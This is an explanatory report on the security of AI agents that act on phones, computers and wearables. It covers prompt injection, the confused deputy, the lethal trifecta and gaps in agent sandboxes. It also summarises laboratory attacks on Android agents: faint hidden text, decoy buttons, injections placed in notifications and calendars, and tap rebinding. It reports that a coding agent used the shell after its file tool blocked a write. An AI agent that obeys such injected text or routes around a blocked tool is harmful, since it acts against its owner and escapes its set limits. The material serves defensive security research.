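# Security of AI Agents That Act on Phones, Computers and Wearables, and Who Is Responsible for It

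## How AI agents act on a personal device

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a user's goal. While a chatbot can explain an electricity bill, an agent on a phone can find the bill among the owner's messages, open the supplier's app and fill in the payment. The agent acts by calling local tools, which are functions of the device such as reading a file, tapping the screen or running a command.

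An AI agent on a personal device is a security risk because it reads text that strangers wrote and acts with its owner's access to messages, accounts and money. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (October 2026), the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love an agent's help with orders and bills but trusts none of the commercial ones with his email or bank details. He fears that someone could exploit them or that they could go beyond their instructions. Responsibility is hard to settle because different companies may make the phone, its operating system, the model and the app that takes the payment, and each controls only part of what happens.

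### The agent's cycle

The model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the agent runtime, does the rest by passing it information and carrying out the actions it selects. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and examines the parts of that loop.

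An AI agent starts working in response to an event, usually a message from the user but sometimes a timer. The agent's runtime gathers the request, its own standing instructions, stored facts about the user and descriptions of the available tools, and sends them to the model. The model replies in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments (for a search, the search terms). The runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model, which chooses again. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its limit on steps.

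The user's request and the text of a message from an unknown number end up in one list. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, and all four mixed trusted and untrusted text this way.

On a phone, an agent's tools often return a picture. Microsoft's *MobileExecutor Server* documents the tools of a phone agent whose runtime takes screenshots automatically, while the model chooses only among actions such as tapping, swiping and typing. The software keeps its list of on-screen controls for up to five seconds unless the agent touches the screen, so the model can choose an action based on a screen that has since changed.

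Users can extend many agents with skills, which are add-ons, often written by third parties, that give an agent new instructions or tools. A skill can include its own programs, but it mostly describes how to reach a goal and leaves the model to pick the tools at run time. Pirch and colleagues call this loose coupling a security problem, since one skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and what else is available to the agent. A reviewer therefore can't tell exactly what a skill will do by reading it.

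### Routes into computers, phones and wearables

On a computer, an agent usually works through files and the shell, a text interface for running commands. A program that the owner starts from the shell normally inherits most of the owner's access, so a single shell tool can replace hundreds of narrower ones. Proton's Lumo app, which reached Windows, macOS and Linux on 17 November 2026, can work with local files and run shell commands, and its users can approve or block actions (EconoTimes, *Proton Launches Lumo Desktop With Local File and Task Controls*). OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines, has similar access. Other agents also use the screen. *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Google's paying subscribers can have Gemini work across files, desktop apps and websites in a background window.

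Phones are more closed. Android and iOS keep each app's data away from other apps, and an agent needs some way across.

The most general way for an agent to operate a device is to look at the screen and press things. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a framework of the same name that lets a preloaded assistant open other apps on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. The assistant takes a screenshot, decides what to do, sends a tap, a swipe or some text, and takes another screenshot. The assistant needs a privileged permission and can request up to six apps per session, and Android allows one active session at a time. Gemini's screen automation runs on this framework. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) granted Gemini permission for each app and had it compare Uber fares and repeat an old coffee order.

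Apps that did not come with the phone can do something similar through an accessibility service, an Android function for disabled users that lets one app read and operate the screens of others. Once the owner switches it on in the settings, the agent receives the text and position of each button, either alongside a picture of the screen or instead of one.

A debugging connection lets programmers test a phone's apps from an attached computer. The phone agent in Microsoft's *MobileAgent MCP Commands* uses one to list the installed apps and read their controls. The phone's owner has to enable debugging first, but the computer can then access multiple apps in a way that an ordinary app cannot.

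With system-level input, trusted software inserts touches at a layer below the apps, which receive them much like touches from a finger. Android restricts this ability. Google's *Companion app streaming* describes one role that allows its holder to start apps on a virtual display and play back touches from a connected device. An agent developer needs the manufacturer's or system vendor's help to get this access, as ByteDance had for its Doubao phone in China.

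These methods all imitate a person at the screen, but an agent can also call functions that an app declares. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, an app developer writes a function such as "create task" or "search emails" and describes it in words, and Android adds it to an index that agents can search. Only system assistants that Android authorises may call the functions of other apps. Apple's counterpart is App Intents, which Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) describes as the only framework for connecting apps to the new Gemini-powered Siri. Viticci's *iOS and iPadOS 27* lists as one of the new Siri's main advantages that it can act on, and retrieve data from, both Apple's and other companies' apps. Siri will not get more control over Apple's own apps before spring 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026).

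The difference between functions and screen control matters for security because functions limit the agent to what the app developer chose to offer, while screen control lets it, in principle, press anything a person could. In *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, Google tells app developers that they are "fully in control" with functions, and that with Computer Control the preloaded assistant is. Screen control requires no new code in the app, so an agent may operate an app whose developer never planned for one.

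Wearables mostly rely on a paired phone or a cloud service to carry out tasks. A pair of glasses supplies a microphone, a speaker and perhaps a camera. Meta is bringing its Muse agent to its glasses, and Shanklin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, gives the example of booking a flight while jogging. Rutherford (2026), in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance*, tried Google's own first glasses in November. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's next Gemini trick could change how you use Android XR glasses*, found code for those glasses that could let Gemini switch on the camera by itself to answer a question about the wearer's surroundings. As of October, Google had not released the feature, but it would turn whatever the wearer looks at into input for the agent.

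### Where the model runs and where its tools act

A model running in a data centre can control a person's phone. The phone sends the model a screenshot, the model sends back an action, such as a tap, and the phone performs it. Legouge (2026), in *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu*, describes ARTEMIS, a Google project that lets other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex, operate a real Android phone.

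Other agents run outside the phone. Grush (2026), in *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*, explains that Anthropic's Claude Duet and Meta's Muse run on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in a data centre, and that Duet keeps working when the phone is off. Duet has little access to the phone's own controls, but it has access to the email and work accounts that its user connects to it. An attacker who misleads Duet could do harm through those accounts without controlling the phone.

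Running an AI model on the device does not by itself keep the user's data private. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) argues that running the model locally determines only where the computation happens, not who selects the data, what the system stores afterwards, or what the agent may do. For example, an agent whose model runs entirely on a laptop can still send data elsewhere by email. Data can also leave the device when the agent's tools are local. Gemini's virtual display is on the phone, but Android Authority found a notice in a test version of the Google app stating that trained reviewers look at screenshots from automated apps if the user has left the "Keep Activity" setting on.

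### Permissions, sandboxes and injected instructions

A permission is a rule about what a program may do, and the operating system or the runtime enforces it. A sandbox limits which files, programs and connections a program can reach. An agent's standing instructions can also forbid an action, but Pirch and colleagues stress that only the model applies them, so text that arrives later can override them. A sandbox's limits apply whatever the model outputs, provided that every tool runs inside the sandbox.

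Phone permissions are coarse, which suits apps better than agents. A user who lets Gemini use their electricity supplier's app is approving access to the app rather than a specific task, so an agent allowed to look up a bill may also be able to change the postal address. Asking the user to approve each action would give finer control, but people tire of such requests and start approving everything.

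Prompt injection is an attack that feeds a model instructions that its developer or user did not intend it to follow. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the agent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in content that the agent reads, such as a message or a web page. Google's help page for screen automation, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, warns that injected instructions could make the agent place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages through an app. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that the security community expects indirect injection to be a primary way of attacking agents. An older term for an agent misused in this way is a "confused deputy", which means a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them.

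Researchers usually report the results of such attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. The rate therefore depends on which goal is chosen. Suppose an injected message leads an agent to prepare a payment to the wrong account in 30 of 100 runs, and the owner notices and refuses in 25 of those. The rate is 30% if the goal was to prepare the payment, and 5% if it was to move the money.

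### The parties

The device manufacturer places the device on the market and usually controls its system software. The system vendor writes the operating system. Apple fills both roles for the iPhone, while Samsung sells phones that run Google's Android. The model developer trains the model, and the agent developer builds the runtime around it. These two are often the same company, but not always. *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google lets other developers build their own agents using that model's ability to control a computer.

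App developers write the apps that the agent operates, and skill authors write the agent's add-ons. An app store distributes apps and vouches for their identity, a role that now extends to automation by agents. Siddiqui (2026) found in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that Google's servers send phones a list of the apps that Gemini may automate. Each entry includes the signing certificate of the official Play Store version. On 12 November, the list had 114 apps on the stable version of Android. In India, the delivery app Zomato was on the list, but its rival Swiggy was not.

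The operator deploys and configures the agent. On a personal device, the operator is often the owner, though it may be an employer for a work laptop. The user makes the request. Chung and Badhe also include people who would not appear on a list of companies, such as whoever wrote the content that the agent retrieves and others who share the device.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of an Android phone tells its preloaded assistant to "read my messages and pay the electricity bill". The messaging app offers a search function, while the electricity supplier's app offers none but is on Google's list for screen control.

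| Step | What the agent does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the request, its instructions and the tool descriptions to the model | The user sets the goal; the agent developer writes the instructions; app developers describe their functions |
| 2 | Calls the messaging app's search function with the word "electricity" | The system vendor's software checks the permission; the app developer's code selects the messages |
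| 3 | Reads the result, a notice for €64 due on the 14th | The sender wrote the text; the model developer's training shapes how the model treats it |
| 4 | Requests a session with the supplier's app | The system vendor keeps the list of apps; the user answers the permission dialog |
| 5 | Opens the app on a virtual display, takes a screenshot, taps "Bills", takes another | The agent developer's runtime performs the taps; the supplier's app developer determines what the screen shows |
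| 6 | Compares the two amounts and goes to the checkout | The model developer and the agent developer |
| 7 | Stops and hands the screen to the user | The agent developer sets this rule; the user checks the payee and pays |
| 8 | Looks at the confirmation screen and reports back | The agent developer |

Step 7 follows Google's current design, in which Gemini may pause for passwords, payment details and the final transaction. Singh found that Gemini left the payment to the user. On a computer, an agent with a shell and a logged-in browser might complete the payment itself if the operator has configured it to. Someone wearing smart glasses might hear only the amount and never see the payee.

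The natural place for an attacker to get in is step 3, where anyone who knows the phone number can put text. That text might be a forged bill with the wrong account number, which is ordinary fraud and might fool a person too, or it might be an injection, which contains instructions addressed to the agent to do something else. In either case, the agent has access to the supplier's app that the sender lacks.

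Google tells users of screen automation, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", and this includes mistaken purchases. The user in the table acts at steps 1, 4 and 7, and can see the steps in between only by opening the progress view and watching. Google calls this watching the most important protection against risk, but a user who watches every tap gains little from delegating the task.

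### The product lifecycle

A run like this takes minutes, while the product lifecycle lasts years and covers design, approval, sale, use, updating and the end of support. The support period is the time during which a manufacturer must supply security updates, or has promised to. Some security papers also use "lifecycle" for the stages of a single agent run, from input to final action. Google uses "prompt lifecycle" for the path of one request, and has described defences at each stage of it. A company could defend every stage of that path and still stop patching the phone after three years.

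Agents make the later stages of the product lifecycle more important, because what a device can do changes after someone has bought it. Gemini's app automation started in March 2026 with six apps. It then came to the Pixel 10, a phone released the year before, and in November it reached that phone's owners in Britain, India and Japan. Any assessment of the Pixel 10 before its launch covered a phone on which no assistant could yet order dinner. Chung and Badhe use the term governance drift for changes after a review in what data a system draws on, how long it keeps them, where it sends them or what it may do. Several parties can cause it on the same phone, since the model, the runtime, the list of permitted apps and the operating system can all change separately. An agent developer may also keep updating an agent through the app store long after the manufacturer has stopped fixing the operating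 system it runs on.

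## What threat analysis predicts

Threat analysis means working out what an attacker could make a system do, based on its design. In the electricity-bill example, the stranger cannot open the supplier's app but could use the text message to make the agent open it.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers knew this problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to that directory, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

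The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission for the directory, and it had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

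This works because the compiler receives the output file as a separate item, whereas a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text. A developer can label a stranger's message as untrusted, but *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that the model still chooses the next token based on both trusted and untrusted text.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what counts as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent defence, and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. On this view, developers can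 reduce the risk and the damage but can't remove the cause.

That argument concerns the model rather than the whole agent. In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to how the model takes in text and the damage to the tools it then uses. A runtime can block a tool call whatever the model outputs, but deciding which calls to block is difficult. David C passes on a simple rule that when a model processes a party's text, the model's privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that had read a text from an unknown number could no longer open the supplier's app, so it couldn't pay a genuine bill either.

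Sometimes the user is the person without permission. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who isn't allowed to look up everyone's salaries but asks an agent that can. A child using a parent's tablet could be in the same position. On a personal phone, though, the user normally has every permission, and the attacker is whoever wrote something the agent reads. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises this case as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

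An ordinary permission check allows such an action because it covers only whether the agent may use the app. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the check should also cover where the content that prompted the action came from. Both checks matter for an email inbox, for example, because it holds private data that needs protection and can also contain instructions from strangers.

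### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker can easily steal data through a confused agent if the agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The untrusted content contains the attacker's instructions, which the agent follows by sending out the private data. In Willison's example, the attacker sends an email asking the assistant to forward password-reset messages to them and then delete the messages from the inbox.

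Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline for developers, examines a similar attack on an email assistant, removing one condition at a time. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, the attacker's instructions never reach it. If it has no access to the real inbox, it receives the instructions but has no private data to send. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, it may collect the data but fail to deliver it to the attacker.

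A mail assistant has to see the inbox to manage it, and if it ignores unknown senders, it may miss the electricity bill. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a task often requires one of the conditions, so the designer has to remove another. For a mail assistant, that is usually the outgoing channel. Willison reports that vendors have usually fixed such flaws there too.

It is hard to close every channel through which an agent can leak data. Willison notes that loading an image from a web address can send out stolen data, and so can a link the user clicks. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) lists other channels that remain open even when the model removes passwords from its visible reply, including tool call arguments, the log file and stored memory.

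*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that no permission monitor can prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders if the monitor ignores the content and quantity of data. Suppose an agent may edit a calendar that its owner shares with a sports club. A club member could get the agent to copy a bank code into an event description, and the monitor would allow it because calendar edits are permitted.

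Separate add-ons can also combine to create the conditions for an attack. In a case study in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026), one skill reads email and another sends it. A reviewer who examined each skill separately would find nothing wrong with either. But when the user asks the agent to check the inbox and handle what is needed, a phishing email posing as a message from a business partner gets the agent to send private data to the attacker. The attack fails without the sending skill.

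A filter that tries to recognise injected instructions leaves all of the conditions in place. Willison considers a product that catches 95% of attacks inadequate. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can easily keep rewording a message.

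Willison's three conditions describe data theft, but an agent can do other kinds of harm without meeting all three. Meta therefore widens the condition about an outgoing channel to include any ability to "change state", such as making a purchase. Under Meta's rule, an agent should meet at most two of the three conditions in one session unless a person supervises it. An agent that complies because it has no access to private data could still follow a stranger's instructions to delete a shared folder.

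### Agents compared with operating systems

Operating systems already let people run programs they don't fully trust. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls access to files, memory and the network, and enforces its rules even if the user has been tricked. Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent needs the same arrangement.

In this comparison between an agent and an operating system, the model is the untrusted user and the agent runtime is the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed set of requests a program can make to the kernel, and skills correspond to programs. The model's current text is memory, and files are permanent storage. The gateway, which receives and sends the agent's messages, is the network interface, and the timers that wake the agent are the scheduler.

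Pirch and colleagues then looked for nine operating-system protections in four agents: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox built by Nvidia.

| Protection | Purpose in an operating system | State in the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface | Programs reach hardware only through system calls | Skills can add tools or redirect trusted ones, even in NemoClaw |
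| Process isolation | Programs cannot read each other's memory | Absent; results from all tools share one context |
| Sandboxing | A program reaches only approved resources | Complete only in NemoClaw |
| Application privileges | Each program has only the permissions it needs | Partial at best; IronClaw has four broad permissions |
| Network filtering | Connections go only to approved addresses | Complete in NemoClaw, partial in IronClaw |
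| Safer programming languages | Certain memory errors cannot occur | Partial in IronClaw |
| Small trusted core | Less privileged code needs checking | Nanobot only |
| Protected logs | Programs cannot rewrite the record of events | Skills or tools can overwrite most logs |
| Separation of data and code | The processor won't run data as a program | No reliable equivalent for language models |

Pirch and colleagues also tried 16 attacks on four agents. All 16 worked on OpenClaw and seven worked on IronClaw. None of the four agents prevented one user from extracting another's data or blocked messages to people it had no reason to contact.

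In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) list 116 operating-system mechanisms from textbooks and look for each in AI agents, mainly ones that write software on a developer's computer. Only 11 have a close equivalent, while 65 are missing. Another 26 exist in a weakened form, where the protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that the agent can bypass. By default, these agents run whatever the model outputs with the user's full authority, hence the title's reference to ring 0, the processor mode reserved for the kernel.

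In one of their experiments, a protection in Google's Gemini CLI was weakened because the file tool blocked writes outside the project folder but the shell tool allowed them. The model ended up using the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Li and colleagues conclude that a dependable check must sit outside the model, cover every route, resist tampering and be simple enough to verify, none of which is true of a sentence in the agent's instructions.

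The comparison has limits. Pirch and colleagues acknowledge that separating data from instructions is harder in natural language than in memory, and that the gateway has no exact counterpart because operating-system models usually leave incoming messages out. Li and colleagues identify five problems for which no existing defence transfers directly:

- The agent writes its own audit log and can alter it.
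- When it resumes a saved session, it trusts whatever the file contains.
- It has no trusted clock.
- Error messages arrive as ordinary text, so whoever writes them can influence the next action.
- Tokens cost money, so exhausting them causes a financial loss as well as a stoppage.

Pirch and colleagues treat the model as the user, while Li and colleagues treat it as the processor and leave its behaviour out of their map.

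A more basic problem is that operating systems mostly protect users from one another and programs from one another, while an agent hijacked by prompt injection may do only what its owner is allowed to do. No kernel rule distinguishes a payment the owner wanted from one a stranger suggested when the same agent makes both from the same account. The evidence also comes from agents on computers. Phones already keep apps apart, and Android's screen-control framework limits which apps an agent can open, so the list of missing protections does not fully apply to them.

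### Local data and privacy

Chung and Badhe describe six ways privacy can fail even when the model runs on the device. A meeting assistant, for example, may draw on sources that its task doesn't require. It may let personal email influence a work document, or combine several harmless facts into a sensitive one, such as a colleague's illness. Its summaries and search indexes may outlast the messages they came from. It may send a confidential note to an outsider. Governance drift may change any of these behaviours. Several of these failures can happen without an internet connection, because the person who learns the secret may be using the same device.

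The proposed controls cover what the assistant reads, remembers and discloses. For each task, the system would keep a list of permitted sources and a log of those it refused. Developers would test whether information from one part of the owner's life affects another, and repeat the tests after each update. An inventory would cover everything the assistant remembers, including summaries and inferred facts, so that deleting a message also deletes what the assistant derived from it. A separate component would block disclosures outside the task, and text that the assistant retrieved could not add a recipient to an email.

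Chung and Badhe, who both work for Google, rated the public documentation of four systems from 0 to 3: Apple's on-device models, Apple's private cloud, Google's on-device Gemini Nano and Microsoft's Recall, which stores searchable snapshots of a computer's screen. All four scored 1 for limiting access to data and 1 for keeping contexts apart. A score of 1 means broad controls without limits for each task. None had enough documentation to be rated on how it supervises tools and transfers to remote services. The ratings reflect published evidence, not whether the products leak data, and Chung and Badhe ran none of their proposed tests on the products.

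### Attackers by what they control

Chung and Badhe distinguish seven kinds of attacker access, and Pirch and colleagues separate attacks through skills from attacks by people who can message the agent. Combining the two classifications gives five attacker positions.

| What the attacker controls | Who this could be | What the attacker can try |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Anyone who can send a message or publish a web page | Hide instructions that the agent follows with its owner's access |
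| A skill | The author of an add-on | Supply instructions and program code that the owner installs |
| Another app | The developer of an ordinary app on the device | Use the agent to reach data that the app cannot open |
| The network or a remote service | The operator of a cloud service or of a tool the agent calls | Read what the agent sends, or return false results |
| The device | A family member, employer, repair technician or malicious program | Read stored memories, or edit settings and saved sessions |

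An attacker who controls only the content an agent reads needs the least access, perhaps just a phone number, but must get the model to follow the text. An attacker with access to the agent's files doesn't have to do that. Li and colleagues put a forged entry into saved sessions of three coding agents, and all three loaded it as a message from the user.

Encryption normally stops a stranger on the same Wi-Fi from reading an agent's traffic, so the service the agent connects to is usually the more serious risk. Li and colleagues found that agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs.

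Chung and Badhe leave out attackers who control the whole operating system, who could already read everything without an agent. An agent's memory can make spying easier for someone with less access. They mention abuse survivors, whose partners might search the assistant's history on a shared device.

An attacker can also move from one position to another. *ASTELD* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls a web page could include instructions that make OpenClaw change its own memory files. The attacker could then keep influencing the agent after it restarts.

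### Possible attacks and their frequency

Threat analysis can show that a path to harm exists, and some evidence suggests that its predictions about design are reliable. Li and colleagues checked 25 of their 116 verdicts by testing running agents. Sixteen held, seven needed more precise descriptions, and two changed from "missing" to "weakened". The other 91 rest mostly on documents and argument.

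The model's behaviour can block an attack path that the design leaves open, so the existence of a path doesn't show how often attacks along it succeed. Li and colleagues expected that any text could mislead an agent about the date, but a false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs because the agents checked the system clock. All 16 of Pirch and colleagues' attacks worked on OpenClaw with a Qwen model, but only five worked unchanged with GPT-5.5. They suspect that better-written attacks would have been more successful. They also counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries, which proves that a path exists but gives little information about its success rate.

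*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) identifies five requirements for data theft by a compromised agent: access to a secret, something that triggers the attack, authority to act, an open route out, and someone able to receive the data. Analyzing a phone's design can show that all five could occur together. Estimating how often they do would require the probability of each given the others and the number of people who try, and design documents contain neither. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts would succeed on about a thousand phones if someone texted it to a million, while one that also needs the owner's passcode might never happen.

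## Laboratory attacks on phone agents

Researchers have tried many of these attack paths on real phones and on emulators (phones simulated in software). They usually choose a harmless goal, such as getting the agent to press a decoy button, and count how often the attack succeeds. The six studies below, from 2025 and 2026, all used Android.

### Text that only the agent can see

A phone agent can receive content that a person looking at the screen may not see. Some agents work from screenshots, which record the exact colour of every pixel and so preserve text that is almost the same colour as its background. A screenshot is also a full rectangle, so it includes areas that most phones hide with rounded corners and a hole for the front camera. Other agents receive a list of the elements on the screen, which can contain a button that is transparent or too small for a person to notice.

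Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, used these differences to attack agents from inside an app. Against an agent that uses screenshots, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker publishes an app that works normally but has a decoy button behind the camera hole and a faint message beside it. The message claims, for example, that file sharing is locked until the user presses the button.
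2. The user asks the agent to share a file with the app.
3. The agent takes a screenshot, which contains both the message and the button.
4. The model accepts the message as a fact about the app and chooses to press the button.

The attacker has to write the message before knowing what anyone will ask the agent to do. Li and colleagues therefore built 546 tasks for 13 open-source apps, used some of them to tune the wording, and tested the attack on the rest with five open-source agents and three models. They ran each task three times and counted the agent as misled if it pressed the decoy button within five steps in at least two runs. The attack misled the agents in 67.2% of tasks on average. The button did nothing harmful, so the figure measures how often an attacker could redirect a tap, which is only the first step of a theft.

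Before any tuning, messages that made false claims about the state of the app misled agents 42.3% of the time, compared with 21.4% for messages that promised a shortcut and 11.7% for those that recommended the decoy. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, more reasoning increased the rate on tasks that the app supported, from 43.3% at the lowest reasoning setting to 79.1% at the highest. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons for longer may keep returning to the false message as evidence.

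In tests of whether people would notice the faint text, none of the 186 who looked at screenshots mentioned it, and neither did any of the nine who used the app on their own phones. After learning where to look, 37.1% of the screenshot group still couldn't see it.

An attacker's app can also draw hidden text over other apps, so the user doesn't have to open the attacker's app. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* on five open-source agents that run on a computer and control the phone through a debugging connection. They showed six models a sentence at various opacities. Even at 2%, which is almost completely transparent, each model read it in at least 18 of 20 trials. All five agents also recognised a short command in the rounded corners of the screen.

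The faint sentence contained no instruction, so this test shows that models can read such text, but not whether they would obey it. Zhang and colleagues also relied on earlier vision research to claim that people can't see the text. Li and colleagues' experiments partly fill both gaps, though with different text and different apps.

Zhang and colleagues went furthest with AppAgent, one of the five. They used faint text to make it wait three seconds before its next screenshot. AppAgent saves each screenshot to the phone's shared storage before the computer collects it, and the delay gave the malicious app time to alter the saved file. The altered picture contained an instruction to type certain text. AppAgent inserted that text into a command on the computer without checking it, and the computer ran part of the text as a separate command, so an app on the phone had taken control of a program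 on the computer. In separate tests, the last step worked in all 20 trials on four of the five agents. The fifth encodes text before sending it, which prevents the problem.

### Instructions in notifications, contacts and calendars

An agent that uses an accessibility service receives the text on the screen and sometimes elements that the app never draws. Much of this text comes from other people.

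Suppose an attacker puts instructions in the description of a calendar event. The user asks the agent to summarise the day's appointments, and the agent opens the calendar. The accessibility service passes the description to the model along with the rest of the page. If the model treats the instructions as part of the task, it plans an extra step, and the agent leaves the calendar to carry it out.

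*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Samsung phones with two open-source agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use. The injected text told the agent to open the phone's settings, find the build number (which identifies the software version) and include it in the reply. The 420 trials used two open models from 2026, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6.

| Location of the instructions | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
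|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Window over the app in use | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Window from a different app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Hidden element in a test app | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |

Each MobileRun figure combines 20 trials across four configurations, while each Mobile-Use figure comes from five trials. An attack with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five trials about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a zero in Mobile-Use is weak evidence of safety. Some zeros also leave out partial successes. Qwen never completed the calendar attack in Mobile-Use, but in two of five trials it took at least one step towards the attacker's goal.

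The locations differ in how easily a stranger could reach them. Anyone who can message the owner can put text in a notification, and a stranger can also send a calendar invitation. A stranger would find it harder to edit the notes field of the contact called "Mom", where Deivasigamani and colleagues put their instructions. They also altered one of MobileRun's guides to operating particular apps. That attack succeeded in all 20 trials, but the attacker would first need a way to change the guide.

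*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined similar attacks on a larger scale. The researchers gave agents 142 ordinary tasks in 13 apps on emulators, and placed instructions in emails, messages, social media posts, web pages, files and the output of external tools. The attacker had no app on the phone, much like the stranger who texts the owner in the electricity-bill example. The attacker's goals were more varied and more harmful than reading a build number, and included obtaining private data and spreading phishing links.

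The attack success rate was 66.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 51.6% for Qwen3.5, 49.2% for Kimi K2.5 and 47.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two smaller models trained to operate screens had rates of 44.3% and 40.4%. These rates include attacks that the agent only partly carried out. The rate for complete attacks alone was 58% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The smaller models look safer than they are. Chen and colleagues calculate each rate only from runs in which the agent reached the injected content. The model with the lowest rate, MAI-UI-8B, did not reach that content in 53 of 142 tasks, and so could not obey it.

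Malicious instructions in emails and text messages worked well against all the general-purpose models, while those in the output of external tools worked least often. Attacks aimed at causing financial harm succeeded much more often on Gemini 3 Pro than on the other models. Chen and colleagues found that attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 57.9% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 51.2% with it off. With reasoning on, the model abandoned the task less often and more often tried to fit the attacker's instruction into the user's request.

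### Taps that land in the wrong app

An attacker can also misdirect an agent even when its model has interpreted everything correctly. The model takes several seconds to choose where to tap, and the screen may change in that time. Many agents send only the coordinates of the tap, and Android delivers the tap to whatever is at that position when it arrives.

In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) call the resulting attack "action rebinding". They added the attack to an open-source app and tested six open-source agents on a phone running Android 15. In their main example, the user asks the agent to write a note in a notes app that the attacker controls. The timeline below combines this example with the average delays they measured in one test of the agent AutoGLM.

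| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The notes app opens and shows an ordinary button for a new note |
| 0.42 s | The agent takes a screenshot, and the model starts working out where to tap |
| Between 0.42 and 4.60 s | The notes app opens a shopping app whose purchase button is in the same place |
| 4.60 s | The agent taps the chosen position and presses "purchase" |

The attacker's app can switch at any point in a 4.18-second window. Mobile-Agent-v3 took 3.45 seconds to capture the screen and another 15.43 seconds to act, so its tap arrived after almost 19 seconds. The attacker has to know roughly how long the agent takes and where the target button will be, but can learn both in advance on a similar phone. Qian and colleagues report that each agent's delays were stable across runs.

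A purchase usually takes more than one tap. After the first, the agent takes a new screenshot, detects that it is in the wrong app and tries to return to its task. The notes app then shows another harmless button in the position of the next button the attacker wants pressed. Android usually keeps the shopping app as the agent left it, so the attack can continue from there. Developers limit agents to certain apps as a precaution, but this made the loop more reliable because the agent went straight back to the notes app.

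The attack succeeded in 80 of the 88 supported combinations of task and agent. The 15 tasks varied in length and included sending a text message, taking a photo, installing an app and buying something online. Attacks that needed only one tap worked every time. AppAgent accounted for five of the eight failures. It chooses where to tap from a list of on-screen elements, and the notification the attack used to bring it back wasn't on that list.

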